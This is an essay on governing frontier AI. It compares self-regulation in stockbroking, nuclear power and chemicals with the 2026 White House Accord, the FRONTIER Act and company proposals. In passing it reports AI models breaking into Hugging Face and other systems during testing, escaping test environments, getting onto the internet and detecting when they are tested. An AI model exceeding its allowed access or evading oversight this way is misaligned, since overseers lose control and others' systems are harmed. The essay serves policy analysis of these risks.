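Stockbroking is less dangerous than nuclear power, but it has an unusually powerful private regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises about 3,300 American brokerage firms and more than 600,000 people who work for them. It took its present form in 2007, but its predecessor dates from 1939. With few exceptions, a firm must join before it can trade securities for the public. FINRA writes rules, sets the exams that brokers must pass, and inspects firms. It can also fine firms,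 suspend them, or expel them, which ends most or all of their business.

The industry funds FINRA through fees, but public members outnumber industry members on its board. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. Most of FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and inspects FINRA.

The SEC's supervision of FINRA has mattered. In 1994 two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed from published prices that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar, which kept trading expensive for customers. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police those dealers and made it reform.

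FINRA's later record is mixed. In 2009 its own review found that it had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. But the SEC failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud despite receiving six substantial complaints, so a government agency wouldn't necessarily have done better.

Critics also think FINRA is too gentle with repeat offenders. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its public records to study American financial advisers, and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA can ban such people, but in many cases it hadn't. However, the economists could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes brokers' records.

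In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated what would happen if house prices fell, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### Would the same arrangements work for AI?

| Industry | Who did the work | Who checked it | Sanctions | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
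| Chemicals | Each company | The company itself, then auditors it hired | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Emissions and accidents at each plant |
| Nuclear power | Plant operators | INPO and the NRC | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, shutdown by the NRC | Plant grades, emergency shutdowns, smaller mishaps |
| Aviation | Manufacturers | Their own employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA | Refusal of a certificate, grounding | Compliance with standards, accidents |
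| Stockbroking | Brokerage firms | FINRA, under the SEC | Fines, bans, expulsion | Complaints and misconduct records |

Andrew King, who co-wrote two of the studies of Responsible Care, lists what effective programmes have in common in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They have pressure from government or campaigners, clear and impartial evaluation, and a way to revise the rules. He adds that the more successful programmes often use outside checkers. Evidence from the four industries broadly supports this list, though outside checkers did little for Responsible Care when they checked only paperwork.

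The US has no equivalent of the NRC for AI, since CAISI can't give developers orders. If an AI version of INPO found that a developer's containment was dangerously weak, it couldn't turn to a regulator with clear legal power to halt the work. A regulator with that power would also have to keep using it. When regulators relax because an industry inspects itself, as they seem to have done with members of Responsible Care, the industry loses one of its main reasons to inspect itself well.

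It is less clear whether AI developers share a common fate. Direct rivals can suffer from each other's mistakes. Barnett and King cite research showing that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company at fault. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, apparently treating a rival's accident as its own problem. But when OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic pointed to its own safeguards and carried on.

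Nuclear companies had less to lose by helping each other, because regulation limited competition between them. An AI developer that fixes a rival's safety problem may lose customers to that rival. A shared reputation can also lead companies to improve the reputation instead of the product. Chemical companies' share prices recovered after Bhopal without any clear sign that the new programme had reduced pollution.

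The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation, but it was frightening enough to transform the nuclear industry. The break-ins of summer 2026 could do the same for AI. But the next serious accident may be much worse, so it would be reckless to wait for one before setting up an inspection system.

Measuring whether a safety programme works may be the hardest problem. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care because the law made some 1,500 companies report the same kinds of figures. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and catastrophes may be very rare. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a new safety programme would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without the programme and 78% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the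 programme worked.

INPO gets around this by tracking smaller events that could lead to serious ones, and it aims to halve them within ten years. AI developers could count escapes from test environments, break-ins to other people's systems, and cases in which monitors missed misbehaviour. They would need common definitions and some outside check on how hard each company looked, or the company that looked hardest would appear the most dangerous. Setting this up could take a while. The plants that INPO works with, including those abroad, have all reported the same data for only about three years, according to Gallier's interview with Place.

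Expulsion works as a sanction only if a company needs to be a member. A chemical company could leave its trade association and keep making chemicals, but a nuclear operator that left INPO would risk its insurance, and a broker outside FINRA would lose its business. An AI developer could currently leave any voluntary body and keep operating. If developers had to carry insurance, insurers could make membership a condition of coverage, although they may be unable to cover the worst disasters.

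A law could also make membership compulsory, as federal law does for brokers. The government would still need a say in the harshest penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Peer review would be awkward with so few developers, because an inspector on loan from another company would come from a direct competitor and would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets. INPO faces a mild version of this problem with companies that design new kinds of reactor, and is drafting non-disclosure agreements so that they will talk to it. An AI inspectorate would probably need permanent staff on industry salaries. INPO pays such salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what CAISI now gets in a year. Shutting out one of about five leading developers would also be hard when governments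 and businesses depend on its models.

Standards for AI are also immature, and tests go out of date within months, which is a reason to copy INPO's method more than the chemical industry's. INPO's teams judge how well people run a plant without relying on a checklist, so they can respond to a new danger before anyone has written a rule about it. An auditor who certified only that a developer had a safety framework and followed its procedures would do much the same job as the Responsible Care auditors, whose work had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

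## How do current laws, pledges and proposals divide the work?

State and European laws mostly make developers publish how they manage risk, while the June 2026 executive order leaves federal testing voluntary. Any binding national rules would have to come from Congress, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies, legislators and critics argued in the second half of 2026 over what to add. Almost all of them would leave model design to developers, but they disagree about who should check developers' work and whether anyone outside the company should be able to stop a release.

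### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted the text (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

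The Accord has four layers. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company acts.

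If a model in training gets onto the internet through a badly configured server, the monitoring should raise an alarm. The internal team should find out why the server was open and have it closed, and the auditor should test whether the alarm would work next time. The board committee should insist on the repair even if managers object that it will delay a launch. But under the Accord alone, nobody outside the company except the auditor would have to know about any of this.

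The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies, and does not specify what the auditors must test. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

OpenAI already has monitors, outside testers and a safety committee, so little in the Accord is new for it. The Accord could change more at xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

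The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

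The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The first board review could also happen before the standards have any effect. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. And because the standards are internal, each company can apparently set its own.

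### Praise and criticism

The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the Accord has advantages over ordinary regulation. Companies can adapt their controls as models change, and can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them. After an accident, an audit could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. The promises are also public, so the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks them.

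The December dates strengthen that last point, because an investigator can easily establish whether a company hired an auditor by December 31, whereas whether its controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion.

Cato's first serious objection is that new developers that never signed the Accord have no duty to comply, while smaller companies had no say in rules that might later bind them. Its second is that the Accord sets no limits on the government. It is unclear whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether officials might respond to a bad one with export controls like those they imposed on Anthropic's models in June. Cato fears that this vagueness gives the executive branch too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes.

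In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank, mainly objects that the Accord gives companies too much freedom by letting them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could satisfy the third layer by hiring an auditor to examine a few well-run systems, because an auditor can do only as much as its contract allows.

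In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government criticizes the Accord. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The official objects that the Accord's signatories merely "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement no one could prove they had broken. This is a little harsh, because the Accord ends more firmly by saying the companies are "committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But that commitment is still hard to verify if outsiders never see the audits.

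In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, rejects the whole approach. She thinks Meta's experiments in self-governance from about 2018 were meant mainly to keep regulators away. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, never had authority over how the company designed its products. Khan notes that jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence of serious harm to children. She wants officials to use existing product liability and consumer protection law against AI companies now, and Congress then to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

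### What the heads of the AI companies propose

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for much stricter regulation. In September he called for "embedded evaluators" who would work inside AI companies and, according to Khan, for an antitrust exemption that would let developers coordinate a slowdown. Khan accuses him of proposing that AI companies police themselves, which is only partly fair given his June request.

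In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws until early 2026. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview's hacking ability ended that uncertainty, and that the US should now treat frontier models somewhat as it treats airliners.

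Under this plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain level of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the blocking power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism, which Anthropic has a particular reason to want.

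However, if Congress copied the threshold of 10^26 operations from the state laws, the plan's mandatory tests would not cover most of Anthropic's own 2026 models.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by defining frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks. His July proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would create a standards body like FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of its funding, because good staff and large tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

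At first, companies would voluntarily give the body their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before anyone could offer them in the US. The body would first write its tests with the companies' help, then develop secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

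The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. TechCentral points out that the plan doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A ban on selling untested models in the US might influence a Chinese company that wants American customers, but it would do little to stop people from downloading weights from a foreign website.

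OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require CAISI, the US government's existing testing centre, to evaluate frontier models, but wouldn't let it block them. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes another part of the plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

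Denying CAISI a veto protects companies from officials delaying a model for political reasons. But CAISI's evaluations would then matter only if bad results reached people who could act on them. CAISI has published very little since June, so under OpenAI's plan a company might receive an alarming result, release the model anyway and face no public criticism.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately called for an international forum led by the United States. People in every country live with the risks of American models, a problem that the other plans mostly leave for later. The forum would address this problem, but other countries would still have less influence than the United States, whose companies it would oversee.

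In September, the press reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were building their own standards body. They can start one much faster than Congress can pass a law. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) supports this kind of effort. Its author, who sits on the advisory board of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, thinks INPO succeeded because it concentrated on learning about new risks rather than punishing companies that break rules. The article warns that self-regulation of AI will fail unless all the big developers take part. An AI body would also lack the backing that INPO gets from a federal regulator.

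### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Its duties increase with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
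| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass it to an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

An auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, much as the later auditors of the chemical industry's programme did. A verifier must also judge whether the framework is good enough, and can see the company's unredacted records at any time. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

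The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

Breaking such an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day. In the invented example of a company that profits from skipping a costly test, a fine had to exceed $195 million to change its decision. At $10 million a day, the fines would pass that figure in 20 days. The bill's ordinary penalty of up to $1 million a day would take more than six months to pass it, but is still much tougher than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

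The bill also improves on California's law by treating any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is killed or hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified if the models involved were above the bill's computing power threshold.

Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), officials could raise the computing-power threshold but not lower it. This made sense when people expected the best models to need ever more computing power. If better algorithms keep reducing the amount required, officials may need to lower the threshold.

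A verifier would also have to decide whether a company's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can help estimate both, but deciding how many lives to risk for cheaper medicine or faster economic growth is a political choice. The bill lets the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, which it could use to tell them how much risk to accept.

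The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. Developers would have one set of rules, but California and New York could no longer fill gaps Congress left. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own competing AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

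### Certificates in return for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed in 2025 that the government license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

This could attract companies that would fight a compulsory scheme. Courts also move slowly, and a jury may know little about AI, so clear standards set in advance could guide developers better than the fear of a lawsuit. But the reward removes one existing reason to be careful. In the invented example, a company that expected to bear a tenth of the harm stood to save $25 million by running a test. If most of that saving came from avoiding lawsuits over misuse, a certified company would have little reason to run a $20 million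 test unless its certifier required it.

The certifiers would therefore have to be at least as demanding as the courts they replaced. Competition between them might improve their methods, but it might also lead them to make their certificates easier to get. The government would have to watch for this and withdraw the licences of certifiers that did it.

### Leaving developers alone, or stopping them

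Some people think these plans already go too far. City Journal compares anxiety about AI to the alarm over railways in the 1880s, and argues that self-regulation is the most likely way to get sensible measures. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

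In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin argues that governments can regulate how people use AI much more easily than how companies develop it, because the scientific knowledge is public, anyone with money can buy computing power, and no single country can control which AI capabilities exist. Koonin concludes that some attempts to regulate development would do more harm than good.

This argument is a strong reason to doubt that one country's law can keep a capability from existing. It is a weaker objection to rules for the few companies now at the frontier, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Regulating only use also has drawbacks. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule for the company that adapts a product led the original developer to do less on safety. Rules about use also would not have covered the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during testing.

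Others want the law to stop the most advanced development. In a 2025 statement, for example, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters of an international halt concede that it would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and that inspections could leak secrets, but they think a race to build something nobody can control is worse.

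If supporters of a halt are right about the danger, no amount of auditing will be enough, because auditors can only report that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. But to enforce a halt, governments would have to agree on what is forbidden and be able to detect secret training in other countries. They would have to build much of the same testing and inspection capacity that the milder plans require.

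### The plans side by side

Each cell below lists, in order, who performs the task, who checks it, and who decides what to do if the result is bad. A dash marks a task that a plan doesn't clearly assign.

| Plan | Safe model design | Pre-release testing | Capability publication | Internal ethics board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company / internal team and hired auditor / company | Company / internal team and hired auditor / company | — | Company / nobody outside it / company |
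| Amodei | Company / outside testers / government | Outside testers or an agency / government / government | Company reports incidents / government / government | — |
| Hassabis | Company / standards body / company, later the body | Standards body and federal agencies / government / company, later the body | Company / — / company | — |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company / CAISI / company | Company and CAISI / CAISI / company | Company / officials / Congress, on what to disclose | — |
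| FRONTIER Act | Company / auditor and verifier / company, or Commerce in an emergency | Company / auditor and verifier / company, or Commerce in an emergency | Company / auditor and officials / Congress, on what to disclose | Company / verifier / company |
| Private certification | Company / licensed certifier / company, which may lose its protection | Company / licensed certifier / company, which may lose its protection | — | — |
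| Self-regulation | Company / company and its peers / company | Company / company and its peers / company | Company / the public / company | Company / — / company |
| Legal halt | Nobody, above the limit / inspectors / governments | — / inspectors / governments | — | — |

Internal boards get the least attention. The Accord requires each company to have a board committee, and the FRONTIER Act lets a verifier examine how a company governs itself. But none of the plans clearly requires a committee to tell the government when managers overrule it.

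### Who can say no

Under the Accord and OpenAI's blueprint, a company can release a model even after being told it is dangerous. Amodei would give the government the final decision on release. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, agrees that officials need the power to block a release and called the voluntary June order insufficient.

Hassabis would eventually let a private body under federal oversight keep models out of the American market. Courts might object, as one did when FINRA, the private regulator of brokerage firms, moved to expel a firm before the government could review the decision. Exclusion from the American market would be a similarly severe penalty, so an official might have to confirm each refusal.

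The FRONTIER Act has the clearest protections against abuse, but officials could act only when a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted independent verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. That seems right, because a regulator that finds weak containment shouldn't have to wait until a model is about to escape to act. It could first order a repair, and stop the work only if the company refused.

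The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the export controls on Anthropic's models, since the Commerce Department justified those partly by concerns about foreign military intelligence. Officials might still be able to restrict a company's models on a different legal basis.

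### Who pays the checker

Under the Accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act also makes developers hire their checkers, but it bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and requires verifiers to disclose their funding sources. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it verified is found to lack adequate protections, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

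The risk of losing its licence gives a verifier some reason to be strict, but there may be only a handful of very large developers to hire it. A verifier with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if it offended one and that client left. That loss would be immediate, while the failure that could lead to the loss of its licence might never happen.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditing arrangements can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the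 factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone.

Hassabis's standards body comes closest to this model, because all the companies would fund it and no single company could dismiss it. A fee on developers could also fund a government tester, so that its budget would not depend on how much Congress appropriates. The industry as a whole might still put pressure on a body it funds, so the body's board would need a majority from outside the industry. TechCentral reports that Hassabis's plan includes such a majority.

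Smoke pollution is much easier to remeasure than a model's chance of causing a disaster. For AI, a repeat check would have to include a second team rerunning the same test or looking for break-ins that the first team missed.

### Are the tests good enough to be binding?

Amodei thinks the dangers are now clear enough for mandatory tests. Hassabis would have a trial period before requiring companies to pass them. Companies' experience with testing supports some caution, because tests go out of date within months, thresholds depend on small groups of experts, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

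If 10 of every 200 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will flag nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones. About two-thirds of the models it flags will be safe. A short delay for closer study makes more sense than banning all 28, which would be wasteful, or ignoring the result, which would be reckless. The 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act would allow such a delay if the law didn't require the danger to be imminent.

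The test would also miss one dangerous model in ten, so a pass shouldn't count as proof of safety or give a company complete protection from lawsuits. Rules on containment don't depend on such uncertain measurements, so Congress could make them binding now. It could give the harder tests a trial period, with a fixed date for deciding whether to make them compulsory. Without that date, companies could keep saying the tests weren't ready.

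### Do large companies gain from the rules?

Large companies helped write several of these plans. Besides Zuckerberg's part in the Accord, OpenAI's lobbyists have supported regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner reporting cited in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The newsletter warns of a possible shortage of verifiers. If only three firms qualified and each review took nine months, a rich company could wait while a new one ran out of money. It notes that Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review, but a small agency could have a long queue too.

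Smaller developers have a similar complaint about the secret federal testing framework. Fortune reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies present when the White House discussed it with the industry in August. Companies that weren't there may have to meet standards they had no chance to question.

Yet the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. A new developer that has spent less than $1 billion would only have to publish reports and disclose incidents, and could probably afford to do both. The large companies' clearest gain is relief from differing state laws.

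However, how much a developer spends is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that trained a very capable model cheaply, perhaps by copying a rival's outputs, could avoid both the annual audit and the verifier. Under Hassabis's benchmarks, that developer would be covered, while a much larger one whose models were harmless would not. If the covered developer were small, the regulator could pay for the tests from a fund to which the biggest developers contributed most.
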